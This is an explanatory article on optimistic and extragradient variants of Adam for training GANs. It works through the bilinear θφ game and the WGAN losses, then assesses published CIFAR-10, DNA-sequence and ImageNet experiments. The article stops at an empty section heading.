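# How optimistic and extragradient optimizers have performed in training adversarial networks

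## Adversarial networks and the optimizers being compared

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, usually images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated samples and scores how real each one looks. Training changes the weights of both networks in small steps, adjusting the discriminator so that its scores separate real samples from generated ones and the generator so that the scores stop separating them. An optimizer is the rule that converts the slope of a loss (its gradient) into a change of weights. Most GANs have used Adam, which was designed for one network minimizing one loss.

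When two networks train against each other, each changes the problem the other faces. Plain gradient steps can make the pair circle an equilibrium indefinitely, which researchers call rotation. Optimistic and extragradient optimizers change the update to damp this rotation. From 2017 on, researchers combined each idea with Adam, producing Optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam. These often beat the Adam baselines in the papers that introduced them, but few practitioners adopted them. Explaining this record requires knowing what game the networks play, how each update affects it, and how much computation each update takes.

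### The game and its losses

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game through a single quantity that the discriminator D maximizes and the generator G minimizes:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample, z is random noise, E denotes an average, and D outputs the probability it assigns to a sample being real. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p is the density of the real data and q is the density of the generated samples. If the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the game's value is −log 4, the lowest the generator can reach against the best discriminator. The proof allows G and D to be any functions. Actual networks have a finite set of weights and non-convex losses, so the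 result describes the target but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

Training aims for a Nash equilibrium between the generator, with weights θ, and the discriminator, with weights φ. At an equilibrium (θ\*, φ\*), θ\* minimizes the generator's loss when φ is held at φ\*, and φ\* minimizes the discriminator's loss when θ is held at θ\*. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow's survey of the field, uses a local version, in which neither player can gain by a small change to its own weights. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) points out that even a local equilibrium may not exist when the losses are non-convex, and uses stationary points instead, where both players' gradients are zero.

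The original loss gives the generator little signal early in training, when the generated samples are poor and D(G(z)) is close to zero. Let s be the discriminator's raw output before a sigmoid function converts it into a probability. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D, which is almost zero at this stage. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximize log D(G(z)), whose slope is 1 − D, close to one in the same situation. This non-saturating loss has the same fixed points, but the two players' losses no longer add up to zero, so theorems about min-max problems no longer apply directly.

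Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, changed the measure of distance instead. Against a perfect discriminator, the original game has the generator minimize the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. Suppose the real data lie along a vertical line and the generated samples along a parallel line at distance d. The divergence takes the same value for every d except zero, so it offers no slope to follow. The Wasserstein distance, the least cost of moving the mass of one distribution onto the other, is simply d. Computing it head-on is intractable, but a duality theorem turns it into a maximization, which gives the WGAN game:

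min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The discriminator (called the "critic" in the WGAN literature) now outputs any real number, but it must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs for two inputs differ by no more than the distance between them. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced a loose form of this constraint by clipping every discriminator weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. They called this method "clearly terrible" because a wide range makes the discriminator slow to reach its optimum and a narrow one can make gradients vanish.

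Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed how clipping goes wrong. On small artificial datasets, discriminators with clipped weights learned very simple functions and ignored the finer shape of the data, while the weights piled up at the two ends of the permitted range. In a 12-layer discriminator the gradients exploded or vanished at each of the three clipping thresholds they tried. Their replacement, WGAN-GP, adds a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

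λ · E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10

Each x̂ is a random point on a straight line between a real and a generated sample, and ∇D is the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. The penalty pushes the size of that gradient towards 1, whether it is above or below. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that the penalty acts only at the sampled points and leaves much of the space unchecked. Gidel and colleagues note that it also makes the game non-zero-sum, because it depends on the generator's samples but appears only in the discriminator's loss.

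### Two scores for generated images

Researchers cannot measure how far a large GAN is from equilibrium, so they score its images. Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016. It runs each generated image x through Inception, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, which returns probabilities p(y|x) over a thousand classes. With p(y) as the average of those probabilities over all the images, the score is

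exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes. Real images appear nowhere in the formula. A generator that produces one flawless picture per class, over and over, can score very well, and so can one that has memorized its training set. Gulrajani and colleagues, who relied on the score, described it as "somewhat arbitrary".

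The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues proposed in 2017, does bring in the real images. It takes the activations of an inner layer of the same classifier, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ for real (r) and generated (g) images, and returns

‖μr − μg‖² + trace( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

A lower FID is better. FID penalizes a generator that lacks variety within a class, because its covariance is too small. But it doesn't detect differences beyond mean and covariance, and memorized copies still get a good value. The estimate also falls as the number of images rises, so two FIDs are comparable only at the same sample size. Neither score measures convergence, since both can improve while the weights are still circling.

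### Adam, and the order of the updates

For each weight, Adam keeps two running averages of the gradient g and uses them to set the step:

1. mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ, an average of past gradients, which sets the direction.
2. vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ², an average of their squares, which sets the scale.
3. m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β2ᵗ), which correct for both averages having started at zero.
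4. θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η·m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The discriminator's weights follow the same update rule, using the discriminator's own gradient. The momentum parameter β1 sets how much past gradients affect the update. At 0.9, a common choice for ordinary networks, mₜ averages roughly the last ten gradients, and at 0.5 it averages roughly the last two. At 0, the direction depends only on the current gradient. A negative β1 subtracts part of mₜ₋₁.

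When a single network descends a fixed loss, averaging past gradients smooths out noise and speeds progress along consistent slopes. In a game, the old gradients were computed against an opponent that has since changed. Arjovsky and colleagues reported that WGAN training at times became unstable when they used Adam with β1 above zero on the discriminator. When it did, Adam's step usually pointed against the current gradient, and they switched to RMSProp, which has Adam's rescaling but no momentum. Gulrajani and colleagues made β1 = 0 the default for WGAN-GP, although they used 0.5 for one set of experiments on bedroom images. The value 0.5 was later used in the optimizer comparisons too. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Optimistic Adam, used β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.9 in all its image experiments, although the appendix it cites from Gulrajani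 and colleagues recommends β1 = 0.

In a simultaneous update, both players compute their gradients at the current weights before either moves, while in an alternating update, one player moves first and the other responds to the new position. The update ratio is the number of discriminator updates per generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the algorithm with k discriminator steps for each generator step and used k = 1, which required the least computation. In his tutorial, Goodfellow preferred simultaneous updates with one step for each player. The WGAN papers used a ratio of 5:1, on the grounds that a well-trained discriminator gives a better estimate of the Wasserstein distance and therefore a better gradient.

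### A game small enough to solve

A very simple WGAN exhibits the whole difficulty. Suppose the data are numbers scattered around an unknown mean, the generator adds an adjustable shift to random noise, and the discriminator multiplies its input by one adjustable weight. The loss is then the discriminator's weight times the generator's error. After recentering and renaming, the game is

min over θ, max over φ of θφ

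with its equilibrium at (0, 0). The slope in θ is φ and the slope in φ is θ. A simultaneous gradient step of size η therefore gives

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηφₜ  and  φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + ηθₜ

Squaring and adding the updated coordinates cancels the cross terms, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by exactly 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the factor is 1.01. The first step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1). The pair then spirals outward, completing a lap about every 63 steps, and after 500 steps the squared distance has grown by a factor of about 145. This happens without any noise, and a smaller step only slows the drift.

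Alternating steps update φ using the new θ: φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + ηθₜ₊₁. This stops the growth by keeping θ² + φ² − ηθφ constant, so the pair travels around a fixed ellipse without converging to the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, its largest squared distance from equilibrium is only about 10 percent above its smallest. Gidel and colleagues show that the running average of the alternating iterates does approach the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like 1/t, whereas the average of the simultaneous iterates diverges along with them. To fix the problem without averaging, an optimizer must make the last iterate, meaning the weights at the end of training, converge to the equilibrium.

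Momentum makes convergence harder. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous Adam diverges on every bilinear game of this type, whatever the learning rate, β1, β2 and ε. Adam can converge in games where each player's own loss has some curvature near the equilibrium, if the learning rate is small enough. In their continuous-time model, the largest learning rate that works is proportional to (1 − β1)/(1 + β1), so lowering β1 from 0.9 to 0 makes it 19 times larger. When a single network minimizes a loss, by contrast, a larger β1 permits larger steps. Their analysis assumes exact gradients, without minibatch noise.

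### Extragradient and optimistic updates

Let ω stand for both players' weights together, and F(ω) for the pair of gradients, each player's taken on its own loss. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point:

- Trial step: ω′ₜ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ)
- Update: ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ω′ₜ)

In the θφ game with η = 0.1, the trial step from (1, 0) again leads to (1, 0.1). There the slope in θ has risen from zero to 0.1, and the slope in φ is still 1. Applying these slopes from (1, 0) gives (0.99, 0.1), whose squared distance from the origin is 0.9901. The path bends inward because the generator's update uses the discriminator's weight after the trial step. In general, each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below one for any step size under 1. Gidel and colleagues explain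 the effect by comparing the method with an implicit step, which uses the gradient at its own destination. Implicit steps converge on this game at any step size but usually require solving a system of equations each time, and the trial step approximates one with less computation.

The price is a second gradient call, where one call means computing both players' gradients on a minibatch. Extrapolation from the past avoids it by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point:

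- Trial step: ω′ₜ = ωₜ − ηF(ω′ₜ₋₁)
- Update: ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ω′ₜ)

Each iteration now computes one new gradient and stores it for the next. Substituting the update into the following trial step eliminates ω and leaves a rule for the trial points alone:

ω′ₜ₊₁ = ω′ₜ − 2ηF(ω′ₜ) + ηF(ω′ₜ₋₁)

When no constraint such as weight clipping interferes, this is the optimistic update that Daskalakis and colleagues had proposed for GANs based on the theory of online learning. It replaces the gradient in an ordinary step with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This is the same as adding a correction to the ordinary step, −η times the latest change in the gradient, which in effect assumes that the gradient will change again by about the same amount. *Optimistic Gradient Descent in a Bilinear Min-Max Problem*, a documentation page for the optimizer library Optax, describes the correction as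 a form of negative momentum. It gives a general version with separate coefficients for the step and the correction, and code that runs plain and optimistic versions of gradient descent and Adam on this same game.

Because the optimistic update uses both the current and previous points, its effect on the θφ game settles to a constant rate only after a few steps. With (θ, φ) written as the complex number z = θ + iφ, the update is zₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2iη)zₜ − iηzₜ₋₁. For η below 1/2, its two modes multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 ± √(1 − 4η²))/2 at each step. At η = 0.1 these factors are about 0.9899 and 0.0101, so the second mode quickly becomes negligible and the squared distance then shrinks by about 1% per step.

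| Update on the θφ game, η = 0.1 | Factor on squared distance per step | After 500 steps | Gradient calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | 1.01 | about 145 | 500 |
| Alternating gradient | none, bounded | within about 10% of the start | 500 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | about 0.007 | 1,000 |
| Optimistic | 0.9899 (asymptotic) | about 0.006 | 500 |

The extragradient and optimistic updates are nearly the same per step but differ per gradient call. Extragradient uses two calls per step, so a limit of 500 calls allows it 250 steps and a factor of about 0.083. All of these figures assume exact gradients and no penalty on the discriminator, and both assumptions matter.

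Gidel and colleagues show that a change of coordinates splits a larger bilinear game, with a vector of weights on each side and a matrix A between them, into independent θφ games. Each has its step size multiplied by one of A's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. The step must be small enough for the largest singular value, while the smallest limits how fast the whole game converges. If the two differ by a factor of 100, extragradient at half the maximum permitted step is guaranteed to reduce the squared distance to the solution by only about one part in 80,000 per step. The θφ game therefore makes convergence look faster than it is in larger games where some directions are weakly coupled.

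Daskalakis and colleagues proved that in bilinear games with exact gradients and a small constant step, the final weights end up within a distance of the equilibrium set that shrinks with the step size. Gidel and colleagues proved that extrapolation from the past converges at a geometric rate when F is strongly monotone, a condition that generalizes strong convexity to games and that the θφ game does not meet. With noisy gradients, their guarantees apply to averaged weights. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) credits work from 2020 with geometric last-iterate rates for optimistic and extragradient methods in an unconstrained convex-concave setting. GANs built from neural networks are neither convex-concave nor monotone, so none of these theorems applies to them, and using Adam is a further departure from the theorems' assumptions.

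### Optimistic Adam and ExtraAdam

Optimistic Adam keeps Adam's bookkeeping and changes the last line. At each iteration, for each player:

1. Compute the gradient gₜ at the current weights.
2. Update mₜ and vₜ once with gₜ, exactly as in Adam.
3. Apply the bias corrections to get m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ.
4. Set θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2η·m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε) + η·m̂ₜ₋₁/√(v̂ₜ₋₁ + ε).

Optimistic Adam applies the optimistic correction to the steps Adam computes rather than to the gradients. It adds back the previous step's averaged gradient, divided by that step's denominator.

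ExtraAdam, from Gidel and colleagues, builds the trial step into the bookkeeping:

1. Compute the gradient gₜ at the current weights ωₜ on one minibatch.
2. Update both averages with it: m′ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ, and v′ likewise with gₜ².
3. Apply the bias corrections and take the trial step ω′ = ωₜ − η·m̂′/√(v̂′ + ε).
4. Draw a new minibatch and compute the gradient g′ at ω′.
5. Update both averages again: mₜ = β1·m′ + (1 − β1)·g′, and vₜ likewise with g′².
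6. Return to the original weights and set ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η·m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε).

(The last line of the published pseudocode has mismatched indices on m̂ and v̂, apparently a misprint; the reading given here fits the method.) To save computation, a variant that Gidel and colleagues call PastExtraAdam replaces the gradient in line 1 with the one saved from the previous trial point. It still differs from Optimistic Adam in updating the averages twice per iteration instead of once.

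These details change what the optimizers do. Take momentum first, and ignore the denominators for a moment. The direction of an Optimistic Adam step is

2mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = 2(1 − β1)·gₜ + (2β1 − 1)·mₜ₋₁

With β1 = 0, this is the true optimistic update, twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With β1 = 0.5, the second term vanishes, leaving only the current gradient gₜ. Above 0.5, past gradients are added, as in ordinary momentum. So at β1 = 0.5, the setting used in Daskalakis and colleagues' image experiments and in those of Gidel and colleagues, Optimistic Adam takes nearly the same step as Adam with β1 = 0. The two differ only through the change in the denominator between iterations, which is usually small. If Optimistic Adam beats Adam at β1 = 0.5, the improvement may therefore come more from removing momentum than from optimism.

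ExtraAdam has a milder version of the problem. Pure extragradient uses the gradient from the starting point, gₜ, only for the trial step, but ExtraAdam also keeps it in the average. At β1 = 0.5, the update direction is half g′, a quarter gₜ and a quarter older gradients.

The θφ game remains solvable if every denominator is fixed at 1, so these differences can be quantified. Each entry is the factor by which one step multiplies the squared distance at η = 0.1.

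| Denominators fixed at 1 | β1 = 0 | β1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 1.010 | 1.028 |
| Optimistic Adam | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| ExtraAdam | 0.990 | 1.003 |

At β1 = 0.5, all three optimizers spiral outward, ExtraAdam most slowly. For small steps, Optimistic Adam spirals inward only if β1 is below 1/3, and ExtraAdam only if it is below about 0.41. Momentum at β1 = 0.5 is therefore enough to stop the parent methods from converging, even without Adam's adaptive step sizes.

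Adam's denominators cause a separate difficulty. The proofs for the non-adaptive methods show that one measure of distance to the equilibrium shrinks as long as the step size stays within a known limit. Adam gives each weight its own step size, η/√(v̂ₜ + ε), and changes it at every iteration, so a measure that shrinks under one set of step sizes may not shrink under the next. Adam's step size can also exceed the limit. On the θφ game, the optimistic update converges only for step sizes below about 0.577. As the weights near the equilibrium, the gradients get smaller, so does √v̂ₜ, and the effective step grows. With η = 0.1, it passes the limit once √v̂ₜ falls below about 0.17. A decaying learning rate would ease this, but the proof would then have to cover the schedule as well. Gidel and colleagues state that their interest in ExtraAdam is practical and that they offer no convergence proof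 for it, and the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues covers the optimistic update without Adam.

### What each update costs

Published comparisons often compare optimizers at the same number of generator updates, but the computation per update can vary widely. The last column below applies the counts to 500,000 generator updates, the length of Gidel and colleagues' image experiments.

| Scheme | Generator gradients per generator update | Discriminator gradients per generator update | Total over 500,000 generator updates |
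|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| Optimistic Adam, 1:1 | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| PastExtraAdam | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| ExtraAdam | 2 | 2 | 2 million |
| Alternating Adam, 5:1 | 1 | 5 | 3 million |

For the same number of generator updates, ExtraAdam computes twice as many gradients as simultaneous Adam but only two thirds as many as the usual 5:1 baseline, so the comparison depends on which baseline a paper chooses. These counts don't translate directly into running time, because some gradients take longer to compute than others. A generator gradient has to pass back through the discriminator as well as the generator. Under WGAN-GP, each discriminator gradient involves differentiating another gradient, which slows the 5:1 scheme further. Memory use also differs slightly, because Optimistic Adam stores the previous step for every weight and ExtraAdam keeps a copy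 of the weights to return to after the trial step.

Daskalakis and colleagues argued for a 1:1 ratio of discriminator to generator updates because the optimistic correction relies on the next gradient resembling the last one. If the discriminator makes five updates between two generator updates, the generator's previous gradient was computed against an outdated discriminator and is a worse estimate of the next gradient.

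## The case that these optimizers improve adversarial training

The outward spiral in the θφ game occurs without noise or neural networks, so a better architecture or a cleaner dataset cannot fix it. Advocates of optimistic and extragradient methods argue that the same problem affects GAN training in general. Gidel and colleagues put this most directly, writing that gradient descent suits the minimization of one loss but is "not a sound optimization algorithm" for the games used to train GANs. On this view, researchers who proposed new losses and architectures were working around a defect in the update rule, and correcting it should help any GAN because the rule is independent of both.

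Daskalakis and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies stop gradient descent from cycling. They used a small WGAN whose generator has to learn the mean of a two-dimensional normal distribution, and trained it by gradient descent with momentum, with Nesterov momentum (a variant that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead), with a gradient penalty, and with up to 15 discriminator updates per generator update. Every version ended up circling the correct mean. The extra discriminator updates shrank the circle most, since a discriminator close to its optimum leaves the generator with something like an ordinary minimization. The optimistic update converged to the correct mean. It also converged in a second game, where the generator learns a covariance matrix and the loss is no longer bilinear. The gradient penalty was poorly suited to the first game, though, because it pulls the discriminator's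 weight vector towards length 1, whereas that vector is zero at the equilibrium.

Averaging the weights over training also cancels the circling in a bilinear game, and it adds almost no overhead. Daskalakis and colleagues rejected it for neural networks because its guarantee depends on convex-concave losses, so they looked for a method whose last iterate converges. Gidel and colleagues shared this concern but tested averaging anyway, alongside extrapolation, and much of what they found depends on averaging.

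If the diagnosis is right, the corrected optimizers should outperform uncorrected ones across different losses and architectures, do so without averaging, and tolerate larger learning rates. The relevant experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and most used images only 32 pixels wide.

### A distribution with a known answer

Daskalakis and colleagues built a task where they could compute how far a generator is from the true distribution, which image scores do not measure. Biologists often use a position weight matrix to describe DNA sequences that share a function. The matrix gives the probability of each of the four nucleotides at each position. The team drew 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides from one such matrix, held out a tenth for validation, and trained small convolutional WGANs on the rest. Only 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences are possible, so they could count how often a generator produced each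 one and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those frequencies and the true probabilities.

Daskalakis and colleagues compared optimistic updates with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), including momentum, Nesterov momentum and AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients. The optimistic updates used one of three predictions of the next gradient: the latest gradient, the average of all past gradients, or a discounted average that favors recent ones. The researchers trained 50 models from scratch for each optimizer and learning rate, at update ratios of 5:1 and 1:1, and compared the spreads of the resulting divergences.

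They chose the models to compare in two ways. When they picked the learning rate and point in training with the lowest discriminator loss on the held-out sequences, optimistic SGD came closer to the true distribution than its competitors. When they used the final weights, Optimistic Adam did best. Under both rules, optimistic SGD did better at 1:1 than at 5:1, which fits their argument that optimism needs an opponent whose next move is predictable. Plain gradient descent had shown the opposite pattern in the two-dimensional game.

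This is better evidence than such a small problem suggests. The experiment trained fifty models per setting, far more than the five or eight in later image experiments, and its measure is a true distance. The optimistic SGD also has no β1, so its result avoids the ambiguity of Optimistic Adam, which at β1 = 0.5 takes nearly the same step as Adam without momentum. But the generator produced six-letter words, which is a much simpler task than generating photographs.

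### Optimistic Adam on photographs

Daskalakis and colleagues also trained a convolutional WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using minibatches of 64. They ran Adam and Optimistic Adam at update ratios of 1:1 and 5:1. Optimistic Adam at 1:1 reached the highest Inception Scores, ahead of Adam at 5:1, while Adam at 1:1 did poorly. Much of the lead appeared early. By the 19th epoch (pass through the data), the generator trained with Optimistic Adam was producing images that the team found appealing, and neither generator trained with Adam was.

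They then repeated the comparison between the two best performers, Optimistic Adam at 1:1 and Adam at 5:1, in 35 runs. They published a plot of the scores over 30 epochs, with bands from the 10th to the 90th percentile but no table of values, and interpreted it as a win for Optimistic Adam. With 35 runs, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. But 30 epochs is short, since the best generator in the original run came from epoch 94. The runs are therefore evidence that Optimistic Adam learns faster at the start, but weaker evidence about how the two would compare after longer training.

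The result is striking because Optimistic Adam at 1:1 computes only a third as many gradients per generator update as Adam at 5:1. However, Daskalakis and colleagues copied the learning rate of 0.0001, the minibatch size and the penalty weight from Gulrajani and colleagues and used them for every method, without tuning them for either optimizer.

### Extrapolation and averaging, measured separately

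Gidel and colleagues tried different learning rates for every method, trained each for 500,000 generator updates with five seeds, and reported the best score reached during training. They kept β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.9 because these values "seemed to perform well". Their main experiment trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 with residual networks (ResNets), deep networks with shortcut connections between layers. It included Optimistic Adam, so it partially replicates another group's earlier result, with a larger network and tuned learning rates.

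| WGAN-GP with ResNets, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, no averaging | Inception Score, uniform average | FID, no averaging | FID, exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 7.68 ± 0.43 | 23.74 ± 2.79 | 21.89 ± 2.51 |
| Adam, 5:1 | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 8.01 ± 0.05 | 21.65 ± 0.66 | 20.69 ± 0.37 |
| ExtraAdam | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 8.47 ± 0.10 | 19.42 ± 0.15 | 16.78 ± 0.21 |
| PastExtraAdam | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.01 ± 0.09 | 19.95 ± 0.38 | 17.85 ± 0.40 |
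| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 8.18 ± 0.09 | 18.88 ± 0.55 | 16.91 ± 0.32 |

Without averaging, all three newer optimizers beat both versions of Adam on both scores, by margins larger than the spread between seeds. Optimistic Adam scored slightly better than ExtraAdam and used half as many gradient calls. These results are close to what one would expect if the diagnosis is correct.

The highest Inception Score, 8.47, comes from combining ExtraAdam with uniform averaging. Starting from 7.57 with 5:1 Adam, switching to ExtraAdam alone adds 0.33, averaging alone adds 0.44, and the two together add 0.90, slightly more than the sum. At least half of the improvement in that score therefore comes from averaging, which works with any optimizer. Extrapolation contributes more than averaging to the improvement in FID. Starting from 21.65, switching to ExtraAdam alone lowers FID by 2.23 points, exponential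 averaging alone lowers it by 0.96, and the two together lower it by 4.87. The advantage of extrapolation is therefore larger when both optimizers use averaging.

The type of averaging also affects the scores. Uniform averaging, which gives the earliest weights as much influence as the latest, raised every Inception Score in this experiment but worsened FID for simultaneous Adam, PastExtraAdam and Optimistic Adam. Optimistic Adam's FID was 21.23, worse than 5:1 Adam's 19.91. Gidel and colleagues noticed that the averaged generators produced blurrier images, and suggested that FID is more sensitive to blur. With exponential averaging, which favors recent weights, all three newer optimizers kept their lead on both scores.

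They also varied the loss and the architecture, which tests the claim that the benefit should carry over to any GAN. DCGAN, in the table below, is an older, smaller convolutional architecture.

| Inception Score, no averaging | Clipped WGAN, DCGAN | WGAN-GP, DCGAN | WGAN-GP, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 | 6.00 | 7.51 |
| Adam, 5:1 | 5.45 | 6.25 | 7.57 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 | 6.22 | 7.90 |
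| PastExtraAdam | 5.98 | 6.27 | 7.84 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | not reported | 7.98 |

In the middle column, ExtraAdam has no advantage over 5:1 Adam, and with uniform averaging it scored lower, at 6.35 against 6.51. But Gidel and colleagues found that ExtraAdam, which computes fewer gradients, trained considerably faster in wall-clock time, with only a slightly lower final score.

The left-hand column fits the diagnosis less well. A WGAN with clipped weights, unlike WGAN-GP, is a true zero-sum game, so it is the closest of the three settings to the theory. ExtraAdam did best there, scoring 0.33 above simultaneous Adam. Optimistic Adam scored 0.31 below simultaneous Adam, and PastExtraAdam scored about the same as simultaneous Adam. Clipping may explain part of this, because the optimistic update and extrapolation from the past are equivalent only when no constraint interferes. But PastExtraAdam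 handles the constraint properly and still did no better than simultaneous Adam. The result suggests that a fresh gradient at the trial point can matter, and that methods that reuse an old gradient to save computation do not always keep the benefits of full extragradient.

To test the remaining prediction, about learning rates, Gidel and colleagues trained WGAN-GP with the DCGAN architecture using several methods at a range of rates. ExtraAdam's performance fell less at high rates, and they argued that this robustness is valuable in itself because it frees time for tuning other things. The learning rates they selected in their search are consistent with ExtraAdam being more robust. In this experiment the selected rates were 0.0005 for both networks under ExtraAdam and 0.0001 under every other method, and in the other two experiments ExtraAdam's rates were 2.5 times those of the other methods.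 However, the sample images used to illustrate the robustness compare ExtraAdam with averaging to 5:1 Adam without it, so some of the visible stability may come from the averaging.

### The extra step without momentum

Gidel and colleagues fixed β1 at 0.5, so their results don't show how much of Optimistic Adam's advantage came from cancelling momentum. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems*, ruled out that explanation for the extragradient step by setting β1 = 0 for both sides. They call their method optimistic, but it computes a second gradient at a trial point, as ExtraAdam does. Unlike ExtraAdam, it keeps separate running averages for the trial step and the update. With β1 = 0, the update's direction comes only from the gradient at the trial point, as in the original extragradient method.

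They began with an artificial dataset of points in 16 clusters on a four-by-four grid, where failures are easy to see. Over 20,000 iterations, generators trained with Adam or RMSProp collapsed onto some of the clusters or hopped between them. Generators trained with the extra step learned the whole grid and oscillated much less. The team then trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, with a 1:1 update ratio and a penalty weight of 1 instead of the usual 10. On CIFAR-10, averaged over eight seeds, Adam with the extra step had a better Inception Score and FID after a warm-up period, while Adam without it got noticeably worse later in training. They published these scores as curves, and for CelebA they compared sample images by eye.

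Momentum cannot explain this difference. Compute might explain some of it, because the extra step doubles the gradient calls per iteration. The baseline was Adam at 1:1, which Daskalakis and colleagues had found weak, and the comparison left out Adam at 5:1. The experiment isolates the effect of the extra step well, but it does not show that the step outperforms the strongest ordinary training setup.

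Mertikopoulos and colleagues also extended the theory beyond bilinear games. They call a problem coherent if its equilibria ω\* are exactly the points that satisfy

F(ω) · (ω − ω\*) ≥ 0 for every ω

where F is, as before, the pair of gradients. In words, a small gradient step never points away from the equilibrium. In the θφ game the product is zero everywhere, so each step runs at a right angle to the direction of the equilibrium, which is why the pair spirals outward. They proved that with exact gradients and a small enough step size, the extragradient method converges in every coherent problem and never moves away from the solution it approaches. Some coherent problems are not convex-concave, so this was a real extension.

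With noisy gradients, the theorem applies only when the product is strictly positive away from the equilibria, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient steps also converge under that condition. Their theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either method for training on minibatches, so any preference has to rest on the experiments.

### A proof for an adaptive method

None of these theorems covers Adam with its changing step sizes. *Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Liu, Mroueh and colleagues, 2019) instead analyzes Optimistic AdaGrad, which combines the optimistic update with AdaGrad's step sizes. This method corresponds to Optimistic Adam with β1 = 0, β2 approaching 1 and a decaying learning rate. AdaGrad's accumulated sum never falls, so the step size for a given weight never rises.

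The proof covers some games that are neither convex nor concave. Suppose the accumulated gradient of each weight grows no faster than k^α over k iterations, with α between 0 and 1/2. The number of iterations needed to bring the average gradient down to size ε then grows like ε^(−2/(1−α)). In the worst case, α = 1/2, halving ε takes 16 times as many iterations. Liu and colleagues measured an α of about 0.2 when training a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 when training a WGAN on bedroom photographs. At α = 0.2, halving ε takes fewer than six times as many iterations. They suggest that adaptive optimizers outperform SGD on GANs because the accumulated gradients grow this slowly.

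The guarantee requires the strong assumptions that at least one point ω\* satisfies the inequality above and that the weights and gradients stay bounded. Liu and colleagues argue that normalization keeps the weights bounded, but they assume without checking that GANs satisfy the inequality. Their measure of success also divides the gradient by the same accumulated sums, so a gradient of a given size counts for less as training goes on.

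One set of experiments on CIFAR-10 compared Optimistic AdaGrad with Adam, run with five discriminator updates per generator update, and with an optimistic method without adaptive step sizes. Five learning rates were tried for each method at a minibatch size of 64, and the best was reused for sizes 128 and 256. Optimistic AdaGrad reached higher Inception Scores than both other methods. It is hard to say how much optimism contributed, because the experiments didn't include AdaGrad without optimism, and Optimistic AdaGrad also differs from Adam in having no momentum and steps that keep shrinking.

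Liu and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet, a much harder dataset, using a Self-Attention GAN, a larger model in which distant parts of an image can influence each other. Optimistic AdaGrad beat simultaneous Adam on both Inception Score and FID when both used the same learning rates. Alternating Adam, the standard choice for this model, collapsed. They did not count the collapse as a win for their method, since they had halved the minibatch size from 256 to 128 while keeping the published learning rates, and they wrote that more tuning would eventually have made alternating Adam work. The only baseline left on ImageNet is therefore simultaneous Adam, which practitioners did not use for this model.

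### Stepping back from the circle

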